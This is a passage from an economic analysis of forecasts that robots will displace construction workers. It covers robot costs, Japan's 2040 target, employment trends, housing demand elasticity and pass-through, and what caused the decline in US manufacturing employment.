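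Price is another obstacle. Yee and colleagues put advanced humanoids that are safe to work beside at $150,000 to $500,000 each in the United States, and thought that prices would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale adoption. Construction Briefing gives a lower range of $15,000 to $250,000, but for general-purpose robots of all kinds. At the 2018 study's average pay of about $47,600 a year, even the cheapest advanced humanoid would cost more than three years of a worker's wages, before repairs. At $20,000 to $50,000, it would cost about a year's pay or less. Most humanoids also run for only two to four hours on a charge.

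These prices and ratings date from 2025 and could soon be out of date. A forecast for 2040 depends mostly on how fast they change, and nobody has a good way to predict that.

### Japan's target for 2040

The Japanese government wants machines to replace labour on building sites because it expects a shortage of workers. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism announced in *「i-Construction 2.0」を策定しました* (2024) that it aims to cut the labour needed on sites by at least 30% by fiscal 2040, which it equates with raising productivity 1.5 times. (Doing the same work with 30% fewer people raises output per worker by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, so the ministry has rounded up.) The plan covers automating building work, data sharing and site management. In one of its scenarios, a single operator supervises several machines remotely.

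The ministry expects Japan's working-age population to fall by about 20% between 2020 and 2040, while ageing infrastructure and worse natural disasters create more work. If the construction workforce also shrank by 20%, a 30% labour saving would let the remaining workers build about 14% more than before (0.8 ÷ 0.7 = 1.14), so the saving would not have to put anyone out of work.

It is a target, however, and governments set targets partly to spur action. An earlier stage of the programme, which began in 2016, aimed to raise site productivity by 20% by fiscal 2025, according to *i-Construction 2.0 Initiatives at the Kanto Regional Development Bureau* (Ozawa, Tamura and Kodaira, 2025). Automation itself is growing fast, but from a very low base. The ministry counted nine projects with automated machinery in fiscal 2025, up from four a year earlier, and 41 with remotely operated machinery, up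 from 21 (MLIT, *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025 年度）の取組成果をまとめました*, 2026).

Under the ministry's roadmap in MLIT's *トップランナー施策等について*, automation would become standard for some kinds of work, such as large earthworks, in six to ten years, and automated construction on large sites would follow in 11 to 15 years. That is about as late as a 2040 deadline allows. The ministry is starting with dams and earthmoving, which already rely on heavy machines, so success there would not show that robots can fit out a block of flats.

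### Employment since 2017

Most of these forecasts are for dates between the mid-2030s and 2057, so they can't be proved wrong yet, but it is possible to check whether employment has started to move in the predicted direction.

U.S. construction employment has grown instead. The industry had about 7 million payroll jobs in 2017, and BLS projections reported by Metal Construction News imply about 8.2 million in 2024, an increase of roughly 17%. If the losses forecast in the 2018 study had come at an even pace, the trades it covered would have shrunk by about 36,000 jobs a year, even with the growth it assumed. The study included no such timetable, so the increase doesn't refute it, but nothing in the figures suggests that displacement has begun.

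More recent data point the same way. Construction layoffs in August 2026 were the lowest since 2000, and economists saw an industry desperate to keep its workers (Phillips, 2026, *Construction layoffs hit lowest level since 2000*). This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because firms could use machines to avoid hiring, which would not show up as layoffs. On software, *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group, which found that AI had not led to significant cuts in headcount.

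British construction employment fell between 2017 and 2024 by about as much as Mace's forecast implied, but the match is a coincidence. Office for National Statistics figures put the workforce at about 2.3 million in 2017 and about 2.1 million in 2024. Spread evenly from 2017 to 2040, the 600,000 job losses Mace forecast would come to 26,000 a year, or a little over 180,000 by 2024. Robots were still rare on British sites in those years, and retirements, the departure of EU workers and the pandemic are much more plausible causes of the fall. A fall in employment therefore can't by itself confirm a forecast about automation.

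Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" is now more than half over. They predicted what machines would be able to do, not how many people firms would employ, so the rise in US employment doesn't prove them wrong either. But so far, it would have been a mistake to avoid becoming an operating engineer in 2013 because they gave the job a 95% probability of automation.

### The modular share

McKinsey also estimated in its 2019 article that 15 to 20% of new building construction in the United States and Europe would be modular by 2030, a forecast that is much easier to check. A modular building arrives on site as finished rooms or sections, while a panelised one arrives as flat pieces such as walls.

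Modular, panelised and pre-cut homes together made up 3% of US single-family homes completed in 2025, according to NAHB's analysis of Census Bureau data. EconoTimes' *AEI Model Estimates 2.4 Million More Starter Homes Under Lot-Size Cap* (2026) gives the total as 975,000 homes, of which 14,000 were modular and 16,000 were panelised or pre-cut. Modular homes, which are closer to what McKinsey's consultants were forecasting, made up only 1.4%.

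The combined share shows no sign of rising. It was also 3% in 2023 and 2024, and NAHB's *Market Share for Modular and Other Non-Site Built Housing in 2024* (2025) describes a steady decline since the early 2000s despite interest in these methods. NAHB's *The Offsite Construction Market Share Flattens Nationally in 2024* (2025) puts the share at 7% in 1998. Even in the Midwest, one of the two regions where these methods are most common, the share was only 7% in 2024. For apartment buildings, the national share fell from 7% in 2023 to 3% in 2024.

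These numbers exclude manufactured homes, once known as mobile homes, which are built on a permanent chassis and follow a separate federal building code. The Manufactured Housing Institute, an industry association, counts 102,962 of them built in 2025 in its *Q4 2025 Top 10 Production and Market Share by Corporation* (2026). Adding them to both the factory-built count and the overall total brings the factory-built share to about 12%. That is still below McKinsey's range, and manufactured homes are a long-established product, not the new kind of factory building that its consultants had in mind.

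The forecast also covered Europe and non-residential buildings, so American homes alone can't show whether it is right. But for modular and panelised homes together to reach even 15% of American single-family completions by 2030, their share would have to grow fivefold in five years, or by about 38% a year.

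## What economic theory says about prices and jobs when building is automated

Counting the tasks that machines could do shows, at best, how many fewer hours a given amount of building would need. A forecaster must also estimate how far prices would fall and how much more people would build as a result. In theory, halving the labour in each house would cut total hours in housebuilding by nearly half, unless buyers respond to lower prices far more strongly than they seem to.

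### Displacement, cheaper output and new tasks

Many economists now analyse automation with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) divides production into tasks, which for a house would include digging, framing and wiring. The tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N, with those where people have the greatest advantage over machines at the top. Machines do the tasks below a point I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I, while new kinds of work for people raise N. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of value added is N − I, so if machines do 40% of the tasks, workers receive 60% of the value added.

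The model's measure of labour demand is the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Automation has two opposing effects on the wage bill. It lowers costs, which raises value added and with it the demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). It also takes tasks away from people, which lowers labour's share of value added (the displacement effect). Suppose framing contractors have value added of $100 million and pay $70 million of it in wages. If robots reduce labour's share from 70% to 50%, value added has to reach $140 million to keep the wage bill at $70 million. How a change in the wage bill divides between jobs and pay depends on the labour market, which the model leaves out.

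The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves, so the machines that hurt workers most are those only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. A bricklaying robot that cost 95% as much as the masons it replaced would take all of their work while making the wall hardly any cheaper. Early construction robots could easily be like this, because a contractor has a reason to buy one as soon as it saves a little money.

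Automation saves more where workers are scarce and expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why it appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing quickly, than in the United States. If they are right, Japan's plan to cut site labour by 30% is a poor guide to how the same robots would affect American building workers.

Some tools make workers more productive without taking over their tasks, as a nail gun does for a carpenter. *Tasks at Work* (2026) points out that early research on wage inequality assumed all technology worked this way. In the standard models, making skilled workers more productive always raised unskilled workers' pay too, so economists who relied on these models had little reason to worry about displacement.

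New tasks can offset displacement. On a highly automated site, people might supervise several machines from a cabin or prepare drawings precise enough for a robot to follow. Across the American economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced labour demand by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer both effects from changes in labour's share of income that wages and capital costs can't explain, so a rise in profit margins could look like automation in their figures.

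Acemoglu and Restrepo found that construction was one of the sectors where labour's share of value added fell after 1987, but they left out the self-employed. Goolsbee and Syverson measured labour's share of construction revenue instead, and found that it had risen since the early 1950s. Neither result is good evidence of how far machines have displaced building workers.

In the model, as in PwC's forecast, growth in other industries can make up for jobs lost in construction. The effect on total labour demand is better if those industries spend a larger share of their value added on labour than construction does.

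Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that employers target work for automation when it pays more than the workers could earn elsewhere, which makes the workers' wage losses larger. Suppose a robot replaces an electrician who earns $50 an hour and whose next-best job pays $35. The employer saves $50 an hour, but the economy gains only the $35 worth of work the electrician does in the next job. The other $15 is a transfer from the electrician to someone else. A robot that costs $40 an hour would therefore save the contractor $10 an hour but leave the economy $5 an hour worse off.

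### Tasks left to people

A house needs a foundation, a roof and working pipes, and having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University build this into a version of the task model. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate output from the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on that each task contributes:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ less than 1

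Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With two tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks contribute 1, output is 0.5. If a machine doubles the first task's contribution, output rises by a third, to 0.67. If the machine makes that contribution unlimited, output rises only to 1, because the second task limits it. Economists call a task that limits output in this way a weak link or bottleneck. For example, if a robot framed a house in an hour, the house would still sit unfinished until the electricians and the inspector came.

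Jones and Tonetti also find that a firm gains almost nothing when it first switches a task to a machine, because it switches when the machine costs about the same as the worker. The gains come later, as the machine improves in ways the worker would not have. In construction, this would mean that jobs are lost before prices fall. The first bricklaying robot to break even would replace masons at about the same cost per wall. Walls would then get cheaper as better robots arrived, with no further loss of masons' jobs in that task.

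Improving the machines for tasks that are already automated is not enough, however. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) up to 2023. They asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic", so the exact percentage is not very reliable. The general point may still help explain why construction gained so little from decades of investment in equipment. Larger excavators speed up digging, which machines already did, but they don't speed up plumbing.

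Automation may benefit the workers who do the bottleneck tasks. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show that partial automation can raise workers' income, because the remaining tasks become more valuable and workers can spend more time on them. For example, a site supervisor who no longer spends the morning rearranging deliveries might catch a misplaced pipe before concrete covers it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures that add up the automatable share of each job will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. The 2018 projection multiplied employment by a measure of this kind.

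Pay may not rise, though, because it depends on which tasks are left to people. Gans warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Economic Innovation Group) that wages and employment can move in opposite directions. If a robot carried the tiles and people set them, tilers would still need their skill and could charge well for it. If the robot set the tiles and people carried them, almost anyone could do the job, and pay would probably fall even if the number of jobs rose. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) find in *The Remainder Effect* that automation raises the returns to skill in the tasks that remain, which mainly benefits workers who have that skill.

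*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes in one model that a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks, so a single bottleneck can protect the whole job. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, a job with τ core tasks disappears with probability β^τ. A job with five core tasks has a 3% chance of disappearing when β is 50%, but a 59% chance when β is 90%. Jobs that seem safe can therefore become vulnerable quickly once machines can do most tasks.

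This result understates the risk to construction workers, for two reasons. The formula treats tasks as independent, but a robot with hands good enough to fit a door could probably fit a skirting board too. An occupation can also survive while most of the people in it lose their jobs.

The bottleneck argument is weakest if machines become general-purpose. A robot that only hangs drywall leaves every other trade as a bottleneck, while a capable humanoid could move on to whichever task was holding up the site. Economists and AI optimists disagree on how soon that might happen. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that large gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of weak-link tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects automation much sooner, with the economy growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in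 the fastest scenario Jones considers. For building, the dispute is largely about robots' dexterity and balance, so software progress alone won't settle it.

### How strongly buyers would have to respond

Suppose robots reduce the hours of labour in each building by a small percentage x. Labour is a share s of the final price, the robots are free, and buyers get the whole saving. The price then falls by s × x percent. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, meaning that people buy ε percent more when the price falls by one percent, the amount of building rises by ε × s × x percent. Total hours change by

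−x + ε × s × x

which is positive only if ε is greater than 1/s. When labour is 30% of the price, as in a typical new American house, the elasticity has to exceed 3.3. The reason for such a high bar is that a robot removes a full 1% of the hours but only 0.3% of the price.

Robots that cost money raise the bar. If they cost a fraction m of the wages they save, and a fraction φ of what is left reaches buyers, the condition becomes

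ε > 1 / (s × (1 − m) × φ)

With m at one half, the elasticity has to be above 6.7 if all of the remaining saving reaches buyers, and above 13 if only half of it does.

A larger labour share makes the condition easier to meet, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Goolsbee and Syverson put labour's share of revenue for the whole construction sector at 41.9%, which gives a threshold of 2.4 if robots are free.

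Published estimates for housing are well below all of these figures. Albouy, Ehrlich and Liu (2016), in *Housing Demand, Cost-of-Living Inequality, and the Affordability Crisis*, find that American housing demand is price inelastic, meaning its elasticity is below 1. Economists have argued over the exact number for decades, partly because they can observe what a household spends on housing but not how that spending divides between price and quantity. Still, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than three for automation to create work in housebuilding.

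Housebuilders sometimes cite a figure that seems to suggest a much bigger response. In testimony to Congress, McCoy (2025) quoted a National Association of Home Builders estimate that every $1,000 added to the median price of a new home puts it out of reach of another 106,031 households. By the same estimate, a 7.5% cut in the price of a $450,000 house would bring it within reach of about 3.6 million more households. About 31 million can already afford such a house by the same measure, so the increase would be only 12%. Most of the additional households would already have somewhere to live and might not want to move.

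Comparable estimates for roads, offices and factories are hard to find. A highway agency with a fixed budget has an elasticity of 1, since it spends the same amount whatever a mile of road costs. A company that needs a warehouse also has to pay for land, staff and lorries, so it is unlikely to want several more just because the building is cheaper. Renovation may come closest to meeting the condition. Owners can put off a new kitchen for years, and labour is a larger share of the bill because there is no land to buy. If labour made up half the price, the threshold would be 2. However, occupied houses are among the hardest places for a robot to work.

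The condition applies to an industry, not to a single firm. A contractor whose robot lets it underbid its rivals can take their work, so it may face an elasticity far above 3.3 and hire more people while the industry employs fewer.

Published elasticities of housing demand measure how much housing people want to occupy in total, and builders add only a little to the stock each year. Suppose they normally add 1% a year, and cheaper building makes people want 8% more housing. Builders could then double their output for about eight years before meeting the extra demand. If robots halved the labour needed for each house, total hours might therefore stay unchanged for most of a decade. Building would then drop back and hours would fall sharply, which a forecast based only on the boom years would miss.

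The Congressional Research Service finds that the number of American homes per household has been fairly steady since 1980, which suggests that much of the extra 8% might go into larger or better houses instead of additional ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a new house sells for $500,000. Construction accounts for 60% of the price, or $300,000, and labour for half of that, or $150,000. Robots halve the hours of site work, which saves $75,000 in labour costs, but they cost half of what they save, so the builder saves $37,500 overall. Construction cost falls by 12.5% and, if the buyer gets all of the saving, the price of the house falls by 7.5%, to $462,500. With the 64% share for construction that JPMorganChase (2026) cites, the price would fall by 8%.

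Builders would now have to sell twice as many houses to keep total hours constant. If the elasticity stays the same as the price falls, the value that would be needed is the ε that solves

(1 − 0.075)^(−ε) = 2

which is about 8.9. If the elasticity were 1, which is generous for housing, output would rise by about 8% and total hours would fall by 46%.

Other assumptions give a larger fall in price. Free robots would double the saving on labour. Faster building would reduce interest and overheads, which make up 1.5% and 5.7% of the price of a typical new house. If the builder saved half of the interest and a quarter of the overheads, the price would fall by another 2.2 percentage points. Robots might also work in sawmills and in cement and window factories. If they made all materials 20% cheaper, the price would fall by another 6 points.

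| Assumptions (site hours halved in each case) | Fall in house price | Elasticity needed to keep total hours constant | Change in total hours if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots cost half the wages saved | 7.5% | 8.9 | −46% |
| Same, with faster building | 9.7% | 6.8 | −45% |
| Same as the first case, with materials 20% cheaper | 13.5% | 4.8 | −42% |
| Free robots | 15.0% | 4.3 | −41% |
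| Free robots, faster building and cheaper materials | 23.2% | 2.6 | −35% |

The price falls three times as much in the last case as in the first, but the loss of hours shrinks only from 46% to 35%. Cheaper materials help site workers more than faster building does, because materials cost much more than interest. They would also eliminate some jobs in the factories that make them, which the table does not count.

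If free robots halve the hours of labour needed, the price elasticity of demand must be at least 4.3 to keep employment from falling, compared with 3.3 for a small cut in hours. The requirement rises because labour becomes a smaller share of the price as robots take over more of the work (17.6% by the time hours have halved), so the same percentage cut in hours lowers the price by a smaller percentage. This weakens the case that automation will start to create jobs once it has gone far enough.

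The table may understate the benefit of speed. Builders in the NAHB's survey earned a profit of 11% on each sale. A builder that finished houses twice as fast could build more each year with the same capital, and competition might then force it to accept less profit on each. But builders also have money tied up in land before work begins, and robots don't shorten that period.

It could also overstate the fall in price, because it assumes that wages stay the same. If the remaining workers became bottlenecks and their pay rose by 20%, the $75,000 still spent on labour would become $90,000. The price in the first case would then fall by only 4.5%, because two-fifths of the saving would go to those workers instead of to buyers.

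None of the cases comes close to halving home prices. The headline of an episode of Fox News Radio's *From Washington* (2026) about modular and 3D-printed homes claimed that innovative construction could do this. With these cost shares, halving the price through construction alone would require free labour and materials at a third of their current cost. Smaller houses or cheaper land could also halve the price without automation.

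### Who keeps the saving

Buyers get the whole saving only if builders can easily build more. In a competitive market, the share of a small cost saving that reaches buyers is roughly

pass-through = η / (η + ε)

where η is the price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which builders increase output when the price rises by one percent. With a demand elasticity of 0.7, buyers would get 74% of the saving if the supply elasticity were 2, but only 30% if it were 0.3. (These values are for illustration.) The rest goes to the owners of whatever stops builders from building more, which in housing is usually land with permission to build on it.

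Limited supply also makes the employment condition harder to meet. After allowing for pass-through, output rises by ε × η / (ε + η) percent for each one percent cut in cost, which is always less than either elasticity. So if labour is 30% of the price and the supply elasticity is below 3.3, total hours in building will fall however strongly demand responds to price.

Glaeser and Gyourko (2018), in *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply*, identify where land and regulation hold back supply by comparing the price of a house with its minimum profitable production cost. This is the lowest price at which a builder could provide the house and earn a normal profit in a place with light regulation. A price well above this cost suggests that something other than the cost of building is keeping prices up. American housing markets fall into three groups on this test, and automation would affect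 each group differently.

In growing, lightly regulated places such as Atlanta, house prices are close to production cost. Most of the saving from a robot should eventually reach buyers there, because a builder who tried to keep it would lose customers to another builder with the same robot and land nearby. *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* concludes that where housing costs no more than construction, only cash or in-kind help such as vouchers can make it more affordable to the poor. But this conclusion takes construction costs as given, and cheap robots would also make housing more affordable by lowering those costs.

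In places such as Manhattan and the San Francisco Bay Area, house prices are far above production cost because builders can't get permission to build enough. On a plot where zoning allows only one house, the house might sell for $1.5 million and cost $500,000 to build, including a normal profit, so a builder can pay up to $1 million for the plot. If robots reduce the building cost by 12.5%, every builder can pay another $62,500, and they bid against one another until the landowner gets the whole saving. The house still sells for $1.5 million because the number of buyers and the number of houses haven't changed.

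Robots could still make housing cheaper in such cities if construction costs were keeping builders from using all the space that zoning allows. Cheaper construction might make it worthwhile, for example, to add two more storeys to a block of flats. It would not help where existing buildings already fill the legal limit. Builders obtained permits for 13,000 new homes in Manhattan in 1960 alone, compared with 21,000 in the whole of the 1990s, and worsening construction technology surely doesn't explain that drop.

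Detroit belongs to the third group, where houses sell for less than they would cost to build. If a new house would cost $250,000 to build and sell for $150,000, robots that cut the cost by 12.5% would still leave the builder with a loss of about $69,000. Cheaper repairs could matter much more there, by keeping old houses in use.

How much of the country resembles Atlanta therefore matters a great deal. *Zoning's Steep Price*, an earlier Cato Institute comparison of prices and costs, found that most American housing was in areas where prices were close to construction cost, usually with cheap land at the edge of the city. This may be less true now. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) report that the rate of housebuilding is substantially lower than in the 1950s and 1960s, when construction was extremely high in almost any market with growing demand.

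Broxterman, Liu and Yezer (2019), in *Why We Still Don't Know Much About Housing Supply Elasticity*, challenge the view that land-use rules make supply less responsive. They show that in standard models of cities, rules that remove the same share of land from development everywhere do not affect the supply elasticity. They also find that supply is more elastic where building inputs are cheaper. If so, automation that makes inputs cheaper would also make builders more responsive to demand, which would somewhat increase its own pass-through. The argument is theoretical, and real zoning is rarely uniform, but it is a good reason not to treat a city's pass-through as fixed.

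Direct measurements of pass-through from new building methods are hard to find. HUD, the federal housing department, says the effect of cheaper construction on affordability depends on how much of the saving owners and renters receive, which is true but not very informative.

The first firm to adopt a cheaper method normally keeps the gain until its competitors catch up. According to *Faster Permits and Robot Factories Help* (Kaufman, 2026), the housebuilder D.R. Horton recently agreed to produce more than 1,250 homes with Promise Robotics, whose robots make components such as stairs and window frames. Promise says the homes will sell at current market rates. Kaufman, who runs a property company and sells advice on land deals, infers that any savings will benefit the builder's profit and schedule. That is probably right, but the deal is weak evidence about long-run prices, because Horton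 is an early adopter and the order is only about 1.5% of the homes it builds in a year, far too few to move the market price.

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for Congress, reviewed a wider range of construction technologies. GAO's *Housing Construction Innovations* covers planning software, building methods and new materials, some of them mature but still not widely used. It finds that they could speed up construction and reduce costs, for example by cutting timber precisely enough to avoid waste, but warns that the benefits "may not accrue equally" among builders and consumers. EconoTimes' *GAO Outlines 14 Options to Expand U.S. Housing Supply With New Technology* explains that builders could keep the savings instead of lowering their prices.

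GAO gives three main reasons builders have been slow to adopt the technologies. More than 20,000 local jurisdictions administer residential building codes, so a design that satisfies one may need changes for the next. Training takes time and money that many builders lack, and new methods can cost more than the old ones at first. GAO's 14 policy options include mutual recognition of codes for factory-built homes, libraries of pre-approved designs, financial incentives and training for inspectors. These might help builders cut costs. They might also make it easier for competitors to enter, which would push builders to pass the savings on. They would do much less where land that can legally be built on is scarce.

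According to EconoTimes, the assessment includes no projection of how many more homes the technologies would provide or how much prices would change. So although it supports the claim that automation could make building cheaper, we can't use it to judge whether the 7.5% in the worked example is too high or too low.

GAO studied much the same question in 1982. It reported that innovations already on the market could each save $300 to $700 on a median-priced detached house, and that the National Association of Home Builders had shown in 1979 how to save about $7,400 in construction costs by combining the latest methods. GAO says some of the obstacles it found in 2026 are similar to those in the 1982 report.

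## What caused the fall in US manufacturing employment

The 2018 projection for construction relied on Ball State University's estimate that automation and productivity caused 87% of the factory job losses between 2000 and 2010. Jill Manzo told Construction Dive that it was "fair to conclude" from this that automation would displace building workers for decades to come. The analogy holds only if automation was the main cause of the factory losses and building sites are similar enough to factories for automation to have the same effect.

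US manufacturing employment peaked in 1979 at just over 19 million (Houseman 2018, *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*). It fell by about 2 million over the next 21 years. It then dropped sharply, by 3.4 million, or 20%, between 2000 and 2007, and fell by another 1.5 million by 2016.

### How Ball State reached 87%

Hicks and Devaraj (2015), in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*, calculated how many workers factories would have needed to make their 2010 output at the productivity of 2000:

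workers needed = actual workers in 2010 × (1 + growth in output per worker)

Factories employed 12.1 million people in 2010, and output per worker had risen by 67.5% since 2000. At 2000 productivity, making the same output would have taken about 20.3 million workers. (The text of Hicks and Devaraj's study gives 20.9 million, but its table matches this calculation.) The gap of 8.2 million is bigger than the 5.6 million jobs that manufacturing lost. Taken literally, this means factories would have added 2.5 million workers if productivity had not changed. Hicks and Devaraj warn against this reading, because people would have bought fewer goods without the productivity gains.

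The famous percentage comes from a separate breakdown, which attributes 87.8% of the job losses to productivity and 13.4% to trade, with growing domestic demand offsetting 1.2%. The study itself puts the productivity share at almost 88%, while a column from Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research gives 87%, so both figures circulate.

The two calculations fit together badly once we look at single industries, including those that supply builders.

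| Industry | Rise in output per worker, 2000–10 | Jobs lost | Extra workers needed at 2000 productivity, as a share of jobs lost | Productivity's share of losses in the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 67.5% | 5,648,000 | 145% | 87.8% |
| Computers and electronics | 350.3% | 694,000 | 565% | 117.7% |
| Wood products | 47.0% | 275,000 | 67% | 81.9% |
| Fabricated metal products | 8.9% | 478,000 | 25% | 97.7% |
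| Cement, glass, brick and similar | 6.5% | 177,000 | 14% | 90.4% |
| Furniture | 5.6% | 328,000 | 7% | 81.1% |

Makers of cement, glass and brick cut almost a third of their jobs, although output per worker rose by only 6.5%. The study's figures imply that their output fell by 27%, presumably in large part because the housing crash reduced construction. I doubt that such a small rise in productivity caused nine-tenths of the job losses, so I would not rely on the study's breakdown, at least for these industries.

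The choice of starting year also matters. Campbell (2017), in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, points out that the same exercise for 1987 to 2000 would show employment growing by 60% if productivity had stayed constant. Productivity had grown for decades without causing a collapse in employment, and its growth, if anything, slowed after 2000, so it can't by itself explain the timing of the collapse.

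### Better computers and missing sewing rooms

Nearly half of the 8.2 million comes from computers and electronics. That industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2000, and by this calculation it would have needed 5 million in 2010. Houseman, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, calls the claim absurd.

The number is so large because statisticians count a better computer as more computer. If buyers will pay 15% more for a new model because it is faster, 100 of the new machines count as 115 old ones, even if the same people assemble them in the same time. Houseman agrees that statisticians should adjust for quality. But the result mostly measures what the machines can do, not how few workers it takes to make them. Between 1977 and 2016, measured output of computers and electronics rose by 19,257%, while output in the rest of manufacturing rose by 45%. (In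 construction the usual worry is the opposite one, that price indices miss improvements in quality.)

A small industry can therefore distort the figures for the whole sector. Houseman starts from an identity that holds for any industry:

employment growth = output growth − productivity growth

From 1977 to 2016, manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private employment overall. Faster productivity growth accounts for 85% of this gap if computers are included and 39% if they are excluded, in which case slower output growth accounts for the other 61%. The 39% is not directly comparable with Ball State's 87%, which is a share of the jobs manufacturing lost over a shorter period.

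Even 39% is not automation's share, because productivity can rise without any new machines. Suppose a sofa maker employs 100 people who sew covers, each adding $40,000 of value a year, and 100 who build frames, each adding $100,000. Average productivity is $70,000. If the firm closes its sewing room and buys covers from China, half of the workers lose their jobs and average productivity rises 43%, to $100,000. The Ball State breakdown would attribute much of this job loss to productivity.

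In a 2011 case study described by Houseman, Thomas Holmes of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis found that American upholstery firms moved cutting and sewing to China and shipped the covers back in kits. They kept building the frames in the United States because sofas are bulky and expensive to ship. Car output is also hard to interpret. The number of vehicles made in the United States fell by nearly 5% a year between 2000 and 2007, while the industry's measured output rose by about 3.5% a year. Better cars probably explain part of the difference, and a shift of parts production and assembly to other countries may explain more of it.

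Accounting can also give the equally one-sided answer that trade caused the fall. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, attributes the loss of 3.6 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to growing trade deficits. That is more than the sector's net loss in those years.

### How many jobs Chinese imports cost

A better way to look for causes is to compare industries or places that faced different amounts of foreign competition. China's share of American manufacturing imports rose from 4.5% in 1991 to 23.1% in 2011, which affected some industries far more than others. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) compares employment in 392 manufacturing industries. An industry's imports might rise for domestic reasons, such as a change in what Americans buy, so the paper uses only the part of China's export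 growth that also appeared in other rich countries.

"Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s" estimates that manufacturing would have lost 560,000 fewer jobs between 1999 and 2011 if Chinese imports' share of the US market had stopped growing. That is about 10% of the total fall of 5.8 million. When a furniture factory closes, its suppliers of fabric and screws lose orders too, and including these effects raises the estimate to 985,000 manufacturing jobs, or 17% of the fall. The estimated loss across the whole economy is 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs.

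The result held up when Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for each industry's investment in computers and high-tech equipment, so automation is unlikely to explain it. The industries that later faced Chinese competition had not been doing unusually badly in the 1970s or 1980s. The size of the effect is less certain. Comparing only industries within the same broad sector cuts the estimated direct loss from 560,000 jobs to 307,000, although the researchers give reasons to think the lower figure is too low.

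Hicks and Devaraj attribute about 750,000 lost jobs to trade, which is between the estimates of 560,000 and 985,000. The two sides therefore differ less over trade than people do in the public debate. The main dispute is over the other nearly five million lost jobs. Hicks and Devaraj attribute those to productivity, which many readers take to mean robots. Acemoglu and colleagues do not say what caused them, and the recession of 2007 to 2009 must account for some.

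Studies that compare places give larger estimates. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes about a quarter of the fall between 2000 and 2007 to China. It also puts the number of jobs lost to China at 1.5 to 2 million, roughly half of the fall, so the two figures can't share the same base. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) gives a figure of 55%, but for the decline in manufacturing jobs as a share of the population from 2000 to 2019. The figure may be higher partly because exposed areas kept losing factory jobs long after Chinese imports levelled off around 2010. These studies measure only differences between more and less exposed areas, so estimating a national total requires an assumption about what happened in the least exposed areas.

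### What is left for automation

Subtracting trade's share from 100% leaves 45% to 90% of the job losses, depending on which of the estimates above is used. Not all of this remainder can be attributed to automation, because it also includes the effects of the recession, changes in what people buy, imports from other countries, and production that American companies moved abroad to serve foreign customers. Campbell, for example, estimates in other work that a strong dollar eliminated 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1995 and 2008, and these only partly overlap with the losses to China.

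Some of the job losses attributed to trade also involved automation. According to Houseman's review, Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that when the United States made its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, some American manufacturers moved production to China. Others stayed and bought labour-saving equipment or switched to products that needed fewer workers. If a firm replaces a worker with a machine because it can't otherwise compete with China, both trade and automation caused the job loss.

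Records of individual plants and firms show the same mixture of causes. The number of manufacturing establishments fell by 22% between 2000 and 2014, so jobs were lost through closures as well as through cuts at factories that stayed open. Imports did not necessarily cause those closures, since a plant can also lose its customers to a more automated American rival. Companies that closed factories often expanded in other kinds of work. Autor and colleagues cite research finding that 40% of the trade-induced shift out of manufacturing took place within firms, which added jobs in fields such as design and marketing. Teresa Fort, Pierce and Schott used such data in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2018). They found evidence that both trade and technology contributed, but concluded that nobody can yet assign each a share.

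Researchers who looked directly for automation's effect found surprisingly little of it in the 2000s. In one study in Houseman's review, which covers 1980 to 2009, the link between investment in information technology and productivity largely disappears outside the computer industry. Where heavy users of the technology did become more productive quickly, their output fell and their employment fell even faster. Output should have risen if machines had been cutting costs, so the pattern looks more like firms giving up their most labour-intensive products. Another study found that the kinds of work people did changed in areas with many routine manual jobs, but there was no net loss of jobs. Industrial robots were still too few to explain more than a tiny share of the losses, as Houseman said in a talk summarised in the Upjohn Institute's *Understanding the Decline in Manufacturing Employment*.

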